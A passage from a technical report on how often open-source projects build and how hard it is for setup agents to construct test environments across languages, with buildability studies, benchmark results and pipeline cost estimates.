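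None of these measurements isolates the time to rebuild a compiled repository. Graviet and colleagues used a Python project, and the breakdown in *Dockerless* separates only the agent's work from the reward. *Pearl* (2025) comes closer, but it trains a model to optimize programs through a compiler rather than to fix repositories. Compiling and running those programs took up most of the training time, and one run lasted weeks.

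Records from environment builders give a rough idea of whether three minutes is realistic. Badertdinov and colleagues' image builds averaged 2.71 minutes across all languages, but an image build can include installation as well as compiling. SWE-Bench++ took about 67 minutes per task from start to finish, mostly for compiling and testing, but this covers several versions of the code and repeated runs. An incremental rebuild could take much less time than either, while a clean build of a large C++ project could take far more than three minutes.

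Slow rebuilds may also affect what a model learns. Some training systems update the model as soon as attempts finish, without waiting for the slower ones. Yang and colleagues found that this favours solutions that run quickly, even when slower ones are better, and they corrected for it by giving longer actions more weight. They studied machine-learning tasks, but training on several languages at once could cause a similar problem, because Python attempts would tend to finish before C++ attempts and contribute more of the updates unless the developer balances the languages.

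## How often ordinary open-source projects build

When a setup agent fails to build a repository, either the repository is hard to build or the agent isn't good enough. Studies without agents measure only how hard the repositories are to build. Researchers download many projects, run each one's standard build command in a container without repairing anything, and count how many succeed. The most detailed of these studies cover Java.

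### Popular Java projects

In *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development*, Khatami and Zaidman (2023) selected 1,454 Java projects on GitHub with more than 100 stars, at least 10 contributors, at least 200 pull requests and a commit after August 2021. They excluded Android projects and those without a Maven or Gradle file in the top folder, which left 1,047. They tried to build the latest commit of each project once, without running the tests, in a container with JDK 11 and a time limit of one hour.

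About 63% of the projects built, including 66.6% of those with Maven and 56% of those with Gradle. The gap may be due to Gradle's dependence on particular JDKs, since the container had only one. Khatami and Zaidman didn't test this, and the Gradle projects may have been harder to build for other reasons. Popularity beyond the entry requirements made little difference. Of the 33 most popular and active projects, 21 (64%) built.

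Most of the code builds in the right environment. The maintainers' own automated builds succeeded for 83.5% of the 843 projects for which Khatami and Zaidman found a result. Maintainers choose the JDK, settings and system packages for these builds, while the researchers used the same container for every project. Of 50 randomly sampled failures in that container, 13 were compilation errors, 10 were dependency problems, and 11 had logs too short to show a cause.

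A successful build also doesn't mean that the tests will run. Khatami and Zaidman tried to measure test coverage in 599 of the projects that had built, and got results for only 310 (52%). Their script had to insert a measuring tool into each build file, which caused some of the failures, so the share of projects with working tests was probably higher.

### Random Java projects from 2016 to 2026

*A Quantitative Study of Java Software Buildability* (Sulír and Porubän, 2016) randomly sampled Java projects with an open-source licence and at least one fork (a copy on another user's account), excluding Android projects and those that call code in other languages. Of the 7,264 projects with a build file, 38.05% failed to build on JDK 8. Maven projects succeeded 65.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for Ant, an older build system that doesn't resolve dependencies itself. Dependency problems caused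 39.2% of the failures and compilation errors 22.1%.

The projects that built had a median of 174 days since their last update, compared with 312 for those that failed. Sulír and Porubän suggest that changes in build tools make it necessary to maintain build files even when the code stays the same. They fixed one failed project, last updated less than a year earlier, by switching from Gradle 2.14 back to 2.10.

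*Large-Scale Dataset of Local Java Software Build Results* (2020) repeated the earlier study on new projects, using JDK 11. Sulír, Porubän and Chodarev (2024) report in *Local Software Buildability across Java Versions (Registered Report)* that 59% failed this time. They suspected that newer JDKs were making builds fail more often, and planned to test this by building the same projects on every JDK version from 6 to 23.

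*Local Software Buildability across Java Versions* (Sulír, Porubän and Chodarev, 2026) did not confirm the suspicion. From JDK 8 onwards, between 30% and 44% of the 2,500 projects built successfully, with the highest rate on JDK 17. Gradle had the lowest success rate of the three build tools throughout.

| Study | Projects attempted | JDK | Share that built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulír and Porubän, 2016 | 7,264, random | 8 | 62% |
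| *Large-Scale Dataset of Local Java Software Build Results*, 2020 | A new set from GitHub | 11 | 41% |
| Khatami and Zaidman, 2023 | 1,047, popular and active | 11 | 63% |
| Sulír and colleagues, 2026 | 2,500, random | Each version from 8 to 23 | 30–44%, depending on the version |

The studies in the table used different projects, so their results don't show a trend over time. Two of the studies used JDK 11, yet their build rates differ by 22 percentage points. How researchers choose projects may therefore affect the rate as much as the build tool does.

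The 2026 study is the most useful for environment builders because it separates failures caused by the wrong JDK from other failures. About 32% of the projects failed on every JDK version, so about 68% built on at least one, but the best single version built only 44%. Sulír and colleagues found it particularly effective to try the long-term support versions 8, 11, 17 and 21. SWE-rebench V2 has base images for all of these except 8.

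Simple automated repairs help too. Khatami and Zaidman report that Hassan and colleagues (2017) built 101 of 187 popular Java projects. According to *Revisiting the building of past snapshots* (Maes-Bermejo, Gallego and colleagues, 2022), Hassan's team showed that automation could resolve 52 of the 86 failures. That would bring the total to 153 projects, or 82%, without a language model.

Even a low success rate leaves plenty of projects for someone who can discard the failures. *The Java Build Framework* (2018) came with 50,000 Java projects from GitHub that its tool had compiled automatically.

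### What happens to old commits

These studies all built the latest version of each project, but agent tasks come from a project's history. In *There and Back Again* (2017), Tufano, Palomba and colleagues tried to compile every commit on the main branch of 100 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation, starting from when each project adopted Maven. They copied the repositories in September 2014 and used the Maven release current at the time.

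On average, 38% of a project's commits compiled. Older commits did worse:

| Part of the project's history | Median share that compiled | Mean share that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of commits | 12.4% | 36.2% |
| Middle half | 23.6% | 36.4% |
| Last quarter | 46.6% | 43.9% |

The medians differ far more than the means because projects vary so much. In a quarter of the projects, at least 84% of the earliest commits compiled, while in another quarter none did. A builder who picks the right repositories can therefore use commits from far back in their history. Apache Qpid Proton, which depended on only two libraries and always used major releases of them, compiled at all 1,759 commits.

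At the other extreme, 18 projects didn't compile at any commit. All were parts of larger projects and relied on a parent project to build. Overall, 58% of the errors came from resolving dependencies and other files.

Some old commits may also have been broken when they were written, so the table doesn't show how many stopped compiling later. Maes-Bermejo and colleagues measured this by rebuilding the same commits in 2020. They found complete histories for 79 of the 100 repositories; the others had disappeared or lost commits. Of 101,811 commits with a Maven file, 22.33% had compiled in 2014 and 14.40% did in 2020. These figures are lower than Tufano's 38% mainly because they count every commit equally, which gives more weight to projects with long histories, and those projects compiled less often.

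In less than six years, 8,257 of the 22,737 commits that had once compiled (36%) stopped compiling, while only 184 that had once failed began to compile. Missing dependencies and other files accounted for 59% of the new failures. Maes-Bermejo and colleagues note that official Maven packages usually remain available, but direct links and interim versions often don't.

Some of the loss may be easy to reverse. Maven Central switched to encrypted connections shortly before these builds, so commits that used the old address could have failed for that reason alone. Maes-Bermejo and colleagues don't say how many did. They also wrote their own build script because the original wasn't available, and differences between the two scripts may account for some of the change.

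They then tried a second set of 80 projects, each with at least 500 stars, five years of development and a commit in January 2020. Of the 281,487 commits with a build file, 34.98% built. The rate was 42% for Maven, 21% for Gradle and 17% for Ant. Gradle's rate was low partly because the researchers' command was set to skip a task called `test`, which made 5,215 commits without a task of that name fail. If all of those had built, Gradle's rate would still have been only about 30%.

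Both studies of old commits conclude that compilation errors make up only 2–4% of failures, but this figure is probably too low. Maes-Bermejo and colleagues put a general Maven error, `MojoFailureException`, in the category "other". When Maven's compiler plugin raises this error, Sulír and Porubän count it as a compilation failure, and it was the second most common Maven error in their study.

The results for old commits suggest that SWE-bench-java's 16% compilation rate was not unusual for Java, although Zan and colleagues chose each environment by hand and should have done better than a fixed script. But compiling is easier than running the tests. For Maven projects, both studies of old commits ran `mvn compile`, which doesn't compile the tests or download Surefire's providers.

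Old software can remain buildable for longer than this. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from old snapshots of the package collection for Nix, a package manager that describes each build's dependencies exactly. It found that functional package management, the approach Nix uses, does enable reproducible builds at scale. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) links this result to Nix's ability to preserve the build environment over time. Most repositories that coding agents work on don't include an exact description of their build dependencies.

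### Evidence from other languages

The Java studies give a base rate for how often projects build, but they can't show that Java projects are harder to build than Python ones without similar measurements for Python. Tufano and colleagues mainly called for studies of other languages, such as C and C++, and in 2022 Maes-Bermejo and colleagues wrote that such studies were still needed.

Seo and colleagues (2014) studied 26.6 million builds at Google and found that about 37% of C++ builds failed, compared with 29.7% of Java builds. But Google's programmers were building code they were still writing, in an environment the company had already set up. The difference reflects how often programmers make mistakes in each language more than how hard it is to install a stranger's project.

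*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) ran one rebuild pipeline on published packages from four registries. The pipeline completed 74.7% of the packages from crates.io (Rust), 70.9% from RubyGems (Ruby), 50.9% from npm (JavaScript) and 49.1% from PyPI (Python). This ranking can't be carried over to agent tasks. The pipeline failed most often because it couldn't find the commit from which the publisher had made the package, whereas an environment builder starts from a known commit.

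A fair comparison of languages would need projects chosen by the same rules, commits of similar age and the same definition of success. The definition is the hardest part because a missing library stops a Java build, while `pip install -e .`, the nearest equivalent for a pure-Python project, can succeed without the library. Python would therefore look easier even if the same share of projects in both languages had working tests. Running the tests in both languages would avoid this bias.

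Sulír and Porubän left out Java projects that call C code because they wanted to test Java's build tools alone. A comparable Python study would have to leave out projects with extension modules, which are the hardest Python projects to build.

### Why identical packages don't mean repeatable tests

Research on reproducible packages compares many languages by one method, but it measures whether two builds produce identical bytes, not how often projects build. In *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, Benedetti and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,000 packages from each of six ecosystems and built them repeatedly, varying the time, time zone, file order and other details.

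According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), all the Cargo and npm packages came out identical, compared with 12.2% for PyPI, 2.1% for Maven and none for RubyGems. The results differ because Cargo and npm write fixed values into an archive's metadata, such as its dates, while most of the other tools record the real ones. The PyPI packages that came out identical used flit or hatch, packaging tools that also fix these values.

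These figures don't measure whether the code works. A Rust package is an archive of source code, so Cargo can pack version 0.3.31 of `time` into identical files every time, even though Rust 1.80 can't compile it. Similarly, Maven's 2.1% doesn't mean that its projects' tests give varying results.

The ranking also changes when researchers compare a rebuilt package with the published one. OSS Rebuild, a project that does this for several registries, gave approximate figures in 2025 that appear in Reproducible Builds' *Project Updates*. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* accepts three levels of equivalence and counts only packages that its pipeline managed to rebuild:

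| Ecosystem | Identical in repeated builds (2025) | OSS Rebuild's figure (2025) | Equivalent to the published package (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 100% | Over 50% | 87.4% |
| npm | 100% | Under 50% | 52.9% |
| PyPI | 12.2% | About 50% | 64.6% |
| RubyGems | 0% | Not given | 79.4% |
| Maven | 2.1% | About 5% | Not tested |

By the first measure npm is far ahead of PyPI, and by the last it is behind. RubyGems goes from last place to second.

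Maven's ranking depends heavily on which projects are sampled. Reproducible Central, a collection of build recipes for Maven releases, covered 706 projects in October 2024, according to *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025). An undated and apparently earlier list from Reproducible Builds covers 659 projects and marks 3,015 of 3,785 releases (80%) as fully reproducible. These projects all have build recipes, whereas Benedetti and colleagues built packages as they found them.

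## One setup agent tested on many languages

Benchmarks for setup agents compare languages more fairly than studies of ordinary builds do. Researchers give one agent projects in many languages, keep the model and the time limit the same, and run the tests to see whether each environment works. In the two largest comparisons, C++ and Java projects were much harder to set up than Python projects, but Go projects were not.

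### MEnvBench

Guo and colleagues created the benchmark MEnvBench to test their setup agent, MEnvAgent. It has 1,000 tasks in ten languages, with 20 repositories per language and five tasks from different versions of each repository. The repositories come from a pool of 8,000 on GitHub that have at least 1,000 stars, at least 200 forks, issues and pull requests, and at least 60% of their code in one language. The tasks date from 2018 to 2025, and each has a pull request with a fix and new tests.

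MEnvAgent first looks for an earlier environment from the same repository that it can adapt. If it finds none that works, it starts from a base image. It installs the project, runs the tests on the fixed code and uses any errors to revise the setup. These are the results with Google's model Gemini 3 Flash:

| Language | Fail-to-pass rate | Pass rate | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 61% | 66% | 2,530 s |
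| Go | 61% | 66% | 3,173 s |
| Ruby | 59% | 63% | 2,399 s |
| JavaScript | 48% | 63% | 3,715 s |
| Rust | 43% | 57% | 4,828 s |
| PHP | 40% | 47% | 2,415 s |
| Java | 37% | 43% | 4,797 s |
| TypeScript | 35% | 43% | 3,632 s |
| C | 20% | 46% | 4,598 s |
| C++ | 7% | 26% | 5,995 s |

The agent does about as well on Go and Ruby as on Python. It does worse on TypeScript than on JavaScript, although both mostly use npm or a similar package manager. TypeScript's extra compile step may be one reason, but the two samples also contain different repositories.

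Which languages rank near the top depends on the agent and the model. With Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, MEnvAgent did best on Go (61%), followed by Python (53%). Guo and colleagues also tested SWE-Builder, the setup agent from the SWE-Factory pipeline. With Kimi-K2, it produced valid environments for 31% of the Python tasks, behind Go at 50%, Ruby at 39% and JavaScript at 37%.

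C++ had the lowest rate with both agents and both models, always 6% or 7%. Java's results varied more between agents. MEnvAgent did much better on Java than on C, but SWE-Builder had the same rate for both languages, 13% with Kimi-K2 and 18% with Gemini.

An agent can also do badly on a language that other agents handle well. With Kimi-K2, an early version of RepoLaunch got 3% of the Go tasks right, compared with 13% of the Python tasks. So one agent's low rate is weak evidence that a language is hard to set up.

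Some of the tasks may be impossible. Guo and colleagues filtered them by the repository's popularity, the size of the fix and the clarity of the issue, but their listed criteria don't require a known working environment. The 61% rate for Python could therefore be close to the best any agent can do, or far below it. The comparison between languages holds only if impossible tasks are about equally common in each.

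### Hours and dollars per valid environment

An environment builder pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Dividing the mean time per task by the fail-to-pass rate gives the average time spent for each valid environment. For Python, this is

2,530 s ÷ 0.61 ≈ 4,150 s, or about 1.2 hours.

For C++, it is

5,995 s ÷ 0.07 ≈ 85,600 s, or about 24 hours.

The same division works for the model's cost, which Guo and colleagues report per task:

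| Language | Time per valid environment | Model cost per task | Model cost per valid environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 1.1 hours | $0.33 | $0.56 |
| Python | 1.2 hours | $0.26 | $0.43 |
| Go | 1.4 hours | $0.24 | $0.39 |
| PHP | 1.7 hours | $0.36 | $0.90 |
| JavaScript | 2.1 hours | $0.42 | $0.88 |
| TypeScript | 2.9 hours | $0.28 | $0.80 |
| Rust | 3.1 hours | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Java | 3.6 hours | $0.40 | $1.08 |
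| C | 6.4 hours | $0.48 | $2.40 |
| C++ | 24 hours | $0.57 | $8.14 |

These figures assume the builder tries each task once and then moves on to a similar one. Retrying the same task would probably succeed less often, because the failed tasks include the hardest ones. The times are elapsed times with 15 tasks running at once, so each hour in the table is an hour on part of a machine. The model costs assume prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, and they leave out computers, storage and human checking.

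The C++ figure is the least certain because it is based on only seven valid environments. Ten would have given 17 hours, and four would have given 42. Kimi-K2 also produced seven, in slightly less time, which gives 21 hours. It is safer to say that C++ takes 10 to 40 times as long as Python than to say it takes exactly 20 times as long.

Building a valid Rust environment takes more than twice as long as building a Python one but uses about the same number of tokens. This fits how Cargo works, since the agent has few decisions to make but may wait a long time for the compiler, and waiting uses no tokens. A PHP environment has twice the model cost of a Python one but takes only about 40% longer.

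A thousand valid C++ environments would cost about $8,100 in tokens, compared with $430 for Python. Both are small sums for an AI company. Time needn't be an obstacle either, because Guo and colleagues later moved their system to a cluster that could run more than 1,000 builds in parallel. At the rate above, it would produce a thousand C++ environments in about a day.

The builder would run out of C++ tasks before reaching a thousand valid environments. At a rate of 7%, a thousand would require about 14,300 candidate tasks, but the filtered pool contains only 7,227. If that rate held across the pool, the C++ tasks would yield about 500 environments. The 60,872 Python tasks would yield about 37,000 at Python's higher rate.

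### Tests that pass with or without the fix

For C, the pass rate is 46% but the fail-to-pass rate is only 20%, because in 26 of the 100 tasks the tests passed on both the fixed code and the code that still had the bug.

The same thing happened in 19 of the 26 C++ tasks that passed, but in only five of 66 each for Python and Go. In JavaScript and Rust, it happened in about a quarter of the passing tasks.

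Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference, but test commands that don't recompile the project and missing optional libraries can both have this effect in C and C++. The agent may also have chosen a command that runs only part of the test suite. Some pull requests' tests may not detect the bug, and changing the environment wouldn't fix that.

MEnvAgent's procedure makes such mistakes hard to correct. It stops revising the setup once the tests pass on the fixed code, and only then runs them on the unfixed code, so the agent gets no feedback when its test command misses the bug. SWE-Builder had a similar gap on C, with a pass rate of 37% and a fail-to-pass rate of 18% using Gemini, so the problem isn't specific to MEnvAgent.

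The ranking of languages depends on the measure. By pass rate, C is slightly ahead of Java and TypeScript, but by fail-to-pass rate it is far behind both. A builder who checks only that the tests pass would think C was of average difficulty and end up with many tasks that an agent can pass without doing anything.

### Multi-Docker-Eval

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu et al., 2025) compares nine of the same languages, leaving out TypeScript. Its 334 tasks come from 40 repositories, each with 1,000 to 1,500 stars and a size of at most 100 MB. All the pull requests date from after 31 July 2025, so the agent doesn't have to get old code running.

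The agent has more to do than in MEnvBench. It receives the repository, a description of the problem and the maintainer's fix, and has to produce both a Docker environment and a script that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. Fu and colleagues ran SWE-Builder with ten models. Averaging their results for each language gives this ranking:

| Language | Mean fail-to-pass rate | Lowest and highest model |
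|---|---|---|
| Go | 54.5% | 46.7–66.7% |
| JavaScript | 41.4% | 17.5–49.2% |
| Ruby | 40.9% | 25.0–51.7% |
| Python | 37.0% | 15.4–49.6% |
| PHP | 27.6% | 7.8–42.2% |
| C | 27.2% | 15.0–37.5% |
| Rust | 15.9% | 9.2–22.5% |
| C++ | 11.4% | 2.2–18.9% |
| Java | 10.8% | 8.6–14.3% |

Nine of the ten models did best on Go. Python ranked fourth, close to its rank with the same agent on MEnvBench. C++ was again near the bottom.

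Surprisingly, no model got more than 14.3% of the Java tasks right. Fu and colleagues attribute the low rates for Java, Rust, C and C++ to system libraries, compiler toolchains and version-dependent settings. For Java, the choice of repositories may matter as much. There are only four Java repositories, and three of them work closely with a database or a search engine: the security platform OpenAEV, the task scheduler db-scheduler and the file indexer FSCrawler. If their tests need such a service, the agent has to get it running in the container, which would be just as much work for a Python project.

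Some of the failures came from testing rather than from building the environment. On average across the models, the image failed to build in 36% of attempts. In another 18%, the agent produced no usable test script, and in 13% the script passed on the unfixed code. Missing dependencies at the test stage accounted for only 3%. Fu and colleagues don't break these failures down by language, so the ranking mixes how hard a project is to build with how hard it is to test.

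The PHP results show why submitted and valid environments should be counted separately. SWE-Builder submitted an environment for 46% of the PHP tasks, but only 27.6% were valid. According to Fu and colleagues, the models often treated a successful installation as a working environment even when the tests couldn't run.

The researchers also tried a short list of standard commands, such as `pip install -r requirements.txt` for Python, on every repository. These were enough to prepare the environment for 67 of the 334 tasks. SWE-Builder did better on those tasks, succeeding on 39% of them compared with 28% of the rest, but it still failed on most of the 67.

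Shi and colleagues ran the benchmark again with newer models. MEnvAgent's overall success rate was 24% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 46% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their own system, which tries several setups in parallel, reached 58% with GPT-5.5. Better models and methods help, but C++, Java and Rust still had low success rates with every method.

RepoLaunch's widest gap between two languages was between Go and C. It succeeded on 40% of the Go tasks in an average of 13.4 minutes, and on 10% of the C tasks in an average of 82.8 minutes. Dividing average time by success rate, as before, gives 34 minutes per valid environment for Go and nearly 14 hours for C, about 25 times as long. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Go having a single set of tools, while C has a mixture of CMake, Make and autotools.

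The ratio is less precise than it looks. Each task had a 90-minute limit, so an average of 82.8 minutes means that most C attempts ran to the limit or close to it, and some might have succeeded with more time. The benchmark also has only about 40 C tasks, so a rate of 10% is about four environments.

### Why Java beat Python in EnvBench

EnvBench, the benchmark by Eliseeva and colleagues, has the opposite result, with Python looking more than four times as hard as Java and Kotlin by success rate. Their best agent, using GPT-4o, correctly set up 196 of 665 Java and Kotlin projects (29.5%) but only 22 of 329 Python projects (6.7%).

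The main reason is that the two groups faced different checks. Java and Kotlin projects had to build with `mvn compile` or `gradle build`. For Python, a program called pyright searched the source code for imports of packages that weren't installed, and a single missing package anywhere in the repository counted as a failure. Neither check was a fail-to-pass test.

Suppose the Python holiday library has an optional module that exports dates to a spreadsheet and needs the package `openpyxl`. If no test uses the module, the test suite can pass without `openpyxl`, but the environment would fail EnvBench's check. To pass the check, the agent has to find and install every optional dependency, including those for documentation and example scripts.

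The Java check requires less work from the agent, because Maven and Gradle download the declared dependencies when they build the project. If the build file is correct, the agent may only have to select the right JDK. For Maven projects, the check also excludes the tests.

Eliseeva and colleagues tested how strict the Python check was. Two of them, both experienced Python developers, wrote setup scripts by hand for 30 randomly chosen projects. All 30 scripts ran without errors, but only 20 projects passed the check. Causes of failure included imports of old Python 2 modules and imports that a program can't follow without running the code. The best agents passed three of the 30, so they did have trouble with Python, even though the highest realistic score was about 67%.

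Python would have ranked ahead under a looser check. The same agent's setup scripts finished without an error for 94% of the Python projects and 82% of the Java and Kotlin projects. That test is too weak for either language, but the reversal shows how much the ranking depends on what counts as success.

Repository selection also lowered the scores, but it doesn't explain the gap. The researchers wanted hard cases, so they removed every project that a simple fixed script could set up. They dropped 309 of 977 Java and Kotlin projects (31.6%) and 62 of 391 Python projects (15.9%). If the agent had also solved all the removed projects, its success rate would have been about 52% for Java and Kotlin and 21% for Python.

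An earlier filter may have made the Python sample less typical. The researchers kept only projects whose top folder contained files for exactly one supported dependency manager. That left 1,487 of 1,688 Java and Kotlin projects, but only 743 of 2,590 Python projects. It's unclear whether the missing Python projects were easier or harder to set up, but the filter removed most of Python's variety.

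EnvBench also used recent versions of active projects and supplied the Android SDK, Maven and Gradle in the Java image, which avoided much of what makes old Java commits hard to build. Its result is compatible with MEnvBench's because a current Java project often compiles once the agent has found the right JDK, while an old one is harder to get through a fail-to-pass test than an old Python project.

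*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup agent on 54 repositories in Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. Its benchmark is called EnvBench but is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name. With four models, the agent produced an average of 43.5 working containers, compared with 23.5 for the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code.

The paper doesn't report results by language, but its totals imply a minimum success rate for C and C++. In its best run, with Claude Opus 4, the agent produced working containers for 49 of the 54 repositories. Fourteen of the 54 use C or C++. Even if all five failures were among those 14, the agent succeeded on nine of them (64%), far above MEnvBench's 26% pass rate for C++.

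The most likely reason is that Cheng and colleagues count a container as working if the image builds and starts without a critical error. They check the container's files, tools and commands separately, and the containers from the best run met about 82% of the weighted requirements on that checklist. Many of the C and C++ projects, such as the compression library zstd and the JSON tool jq, are also well known. Installing such a project may be much easier for the agent than making five old versions of it pass the right tests.

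### Size, sampling and memory

Repository size could explain part of the gap between languages. In MEnvBench, the fail-to-pass rate falls as repositories get larger. Guo and colleagues chose repositories from five size bands, from under 10 MB to over 500 MB, but they give the distribution only for the whole benchmark, so the C++ repositories may be larger than the Python ones.

Multi-Docker-Eval is a partial test of the effect of repository size, since it has no repository over 100 MB. C++ still reached only 11%, so very large projects don't fully explain its low rate. C did better there, matching PHP, which suggests that size or the choice of projects may explain some of its poor result in MEnvBench. Megabytes are also only a rough measure of how hard a repository is to build, because git history can take up much of the space without making the build harder.

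The small number of repositories is a bigger problem. One repository that never works lowers its language's rate by five percentage points in MEnvBench, and can lower it by 20 or more in Multi-Docker-Eval, which has four or five repositories per language. Running ten models doesn't help, because they are all tested on the same repositories.

In a smaller experiment with MEnvAgent, Guo and colleagues tested four MEnvBench repositories per language and found pass rates of 60% for TypeScript and 55% for Go. On all 20 repositories, TypeScript reached 43% with both models, while Go reached 66% with one and 70% with the other. A ten-point gap between languages is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and even a 20-point gap can disappear with another sample.

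The star filters probably matter less, because in every language they exclude the neglected projects that are hardest to build. Guo and colleagues' criteria kept between 15% and 27% of the collected repositories, depending on the language, with Python, Java and C all close to 19%.

Two other selection rules do affect languages differently. The rule that 60% of the code must be in one language excludes hard-to-build Python projects with large amounts of C or Rust. MEnvBench also requires five suitable tasks from each repository. The filtered Python repositories average 35, but the C repositories average fewer than five, so the benchmark can use only the more active C projects. These may be larger and more complicated than a typical C library.

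Memory ran out in 22% of the C++ failures, so more memory might have helped with about 16 of the 74 tasks that failed with Gemini. If all 16 had passed, the pass rate would have risen from 26% to 42%, about the same as Java's. Removing the download timeouts as well would have added about four points. This is the best case, since a project that no longer runs out of memory can still fail for another reason.

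The fail-to-pass rate would rise less. If the rescued tasks were like the other C++ tasks that passed, only about a quarter would have tests that detect the bug, and the rate would be about 11%. At the same average time per task, a builder would then spend about 15 hours per valid environment, still more than ten times as long as for Python.

The models may also do better on Python because their training data included more Python code and more advice on installing it. None of these benchmarks can separate this effect from the difficulty of the repositories. Training data can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ruby does about as well as Python in both MEnvBench and Multi-Docker-Eval, even though Python had nearly six times as many repositories in Guo and colleagues' initial collection from GitHub.

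### Which languages are costly

The evidence that setup is harder than in Python is strongest for C++. It ranks last or nearly last in both fail-to-pass benchmarks, with every agent that covers it, and neither size nor memory removes the gap. With a competent setup agent, Go and Ruby are about as hard to set up as Python, and sometimes easier.

In MEnvBench, JavaScript and PHP take up to twice as long as Python per valid environment. On Multi-Docker-Eval, JavaScript does slightly better than Python. Someone who has built Python environments at scale would have little reason to leave out JavaScript because of setup difficulty alone.

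Java, Rust and C environments are harder to set up than Python ones, but their order is uncertain. In MEnvBench, C takes nearly twice as long as Java for each valid environment, while in Multi-Docker-Eval, setup succeeds more than twice as often for C as for Java. Both results come from few repositories. A fair estimate is that Java and Rust take about three times as long as Python, and C about five times or more. With Gemini, TypeScript takes two to three times as long as Python, but only MEnvBench tested it separately.

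Grouping all non-Python languages together hides most of the variation among them. With Gemini, the nine other languages in MEnvBench have an average fail-to-pass rate of 39%, compared with 61% for Python. But their individual rates range from 7% to 61%, and the gap between Go and C++ is more than twice the gap between Python and the non-Python average.

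## What large construction pipelines record

MEnvBench and Multi-Docker-Eval test setup agents on at most 20 repositories per language. Pipelines that produce training data try thousands, and some builders publish how many candidates they lost at each step. These records are less controlled than benchmark results, because the builder decides which repositories to try in each language and how much effort to spend on each. But they cover far more repositories and include the cost of running a pipeline at full size.

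### From 29.5 million pull requests to 32,079 tasks

For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues started from GitHub Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub, and narrowed the pull requests down in steps:

| Requirement | Pull requests left | Share kept at this step | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | – | 145,306 |
| Changes test files | 8,593,722 | 29% | 101,958 |
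| Linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% | 50,797 |
| Repository popular and active enough | 583,809 | 72% | 21,692 |
| At least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7% | 4,006 |
| Clear issue text, stable results | 32,079 | 78% | 3,617 |

The first two requirements removed 97% of the pull requests before anyone tried to build anything. These losses can differ by language, even though build systems such as Maven and CMake don't cause them. The pipeline recognizes a test file by looking for "test" or "e2e" in its name. Go test files must end in `_test.go`, so the pipeline finds them all. Ruby projects that use RSpec, a popular test framework, have files such as `spec/holiday_spec.rb`, which don't match. Rust developers often write unit tests in the same file as the code, so a pull request that changes only those tests doesn't count either.

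Ruby is missing from the list of candidates by language, although it did about as well as Python in both MEnvBench and Multi-Docker-Eval. The list describes the candidates before any setup, so failed builds can't explain Ruby's absence.

The requirement on repositories is meant to reduce the number of setup attempts. In common languages such as Python, Java and Go, a repository needs at least 25 stars and 15 closed issues. This removes about four-fifths of the repositories but only a fifth of the candidate tasks, because a minority of busy projects supply most of the tasks. In Java, 795 of 3,574 repositories account for 86% of the candidates.

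The largest loss after that comes from setup and testing. The setup agent tried each repository once and succeeded about 20% of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues expect that more attempts, or attempts on several commits, would raise this rate, and extra attempts did help a lot in a smaller test.

Failed setup accounts for most, but not all, of the lost candidates. The 21,692 repositories had an average of 27 candidates each, while the 4,006 that produced any fail-to-pass tasks produced an average of 10. If those 4,006 started with an average number of candidates, they lost more than 60% of them despite having a working setup. Some of those pull requests probably had tests that didn't detect the bug. In other cases, the agent worked out the setup on a recent commit, and it may not have worked on an older one.

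Reusing a setup works for some old commits. The published tasks include a Java commit from 2018 that runs on JDK 21, a TypeScript commit from 2021 that runs on Node 20 and a Rust commit from 2021 that runs on Rust 1.84. They don't show how often reuse fails, because only commits whose setup worked were published.

The agent's instructions also exclude some projects. If a project needs a private package registry or a password, the agent has to stop. The recipe may not include commands that install a language runtime, so a Java project normally qualifies only if it builds on one of the three supplied JDKs. The finished environment has to fit in a single container, which rules out projects whose tests need several services running at once.

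The final step removed 9,270 tasks. Repeated test runs eliminated 970, and the other 8,300 or so had issue descriptions that at least one of three language models rated too vague. Vague issues are a problem in every language, so build systems aren't the reason for those 8,300 removals.

### Build time, model fees and storage

Language-model inference for SWE-rebench V2 cost about $1,900, according to Badertdinov and colleagues. The image builds took about 26,400 job-hours, and the images take up 26.36 TiB.

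If all $1,900 went to SWE-rebench V2's setup agent, the agent cost about 9 cents per repository tried. MEnvAgent's model cost with Gemini was 18 to 57 cents per task. SWE-rebench V2 is cheaper because its agent makes one attempt per repository and the pipeline reuses the result for that repository's other tasks. The agent also runs on an open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder.

The build time matches one build for every candidate at the reported average of 2.71 minutes:

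583,809 × 2.71 minutes ≈ 1,582,000 minutes ≈ 26,400 hours.

Most of those builds did not produce a task with a fail-to-pass test. Total build time works out to 38 minutes for each of the 41,349 tasks that have one, about 14 times as long as an average build.

To compare the builds with the model in dollars, one needs a price for a job-hour. The two cost the same at

$1,900 ÷ 26,400 hours ≈ 7 cents per hour.

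A cloud machine with four processor cores usually rents for more than that at list price, so an outside team would probably spend more on builds than on the model. Badertdinov and colleagues may pay less because they work at Nebius, a cloud company. Nebius' *Behind SWE-rebench* describes how the company builds and stores its task images on TractoAI, a data-processing platform it already used.

The build figure also excludes the tests. The pipeline runs each project's full test suite before and after the fix, and again to check that the results are stable. If a project's tests take half an hour, these runs take far longer than a build of a few minutes.

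Storage costs continue after the pipeline finishes. The images average about 0.84 GiB per task across the 32,079 released tasks. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $580 a month, and the cumulative storage cost would exceed the model fees in the fourth month.

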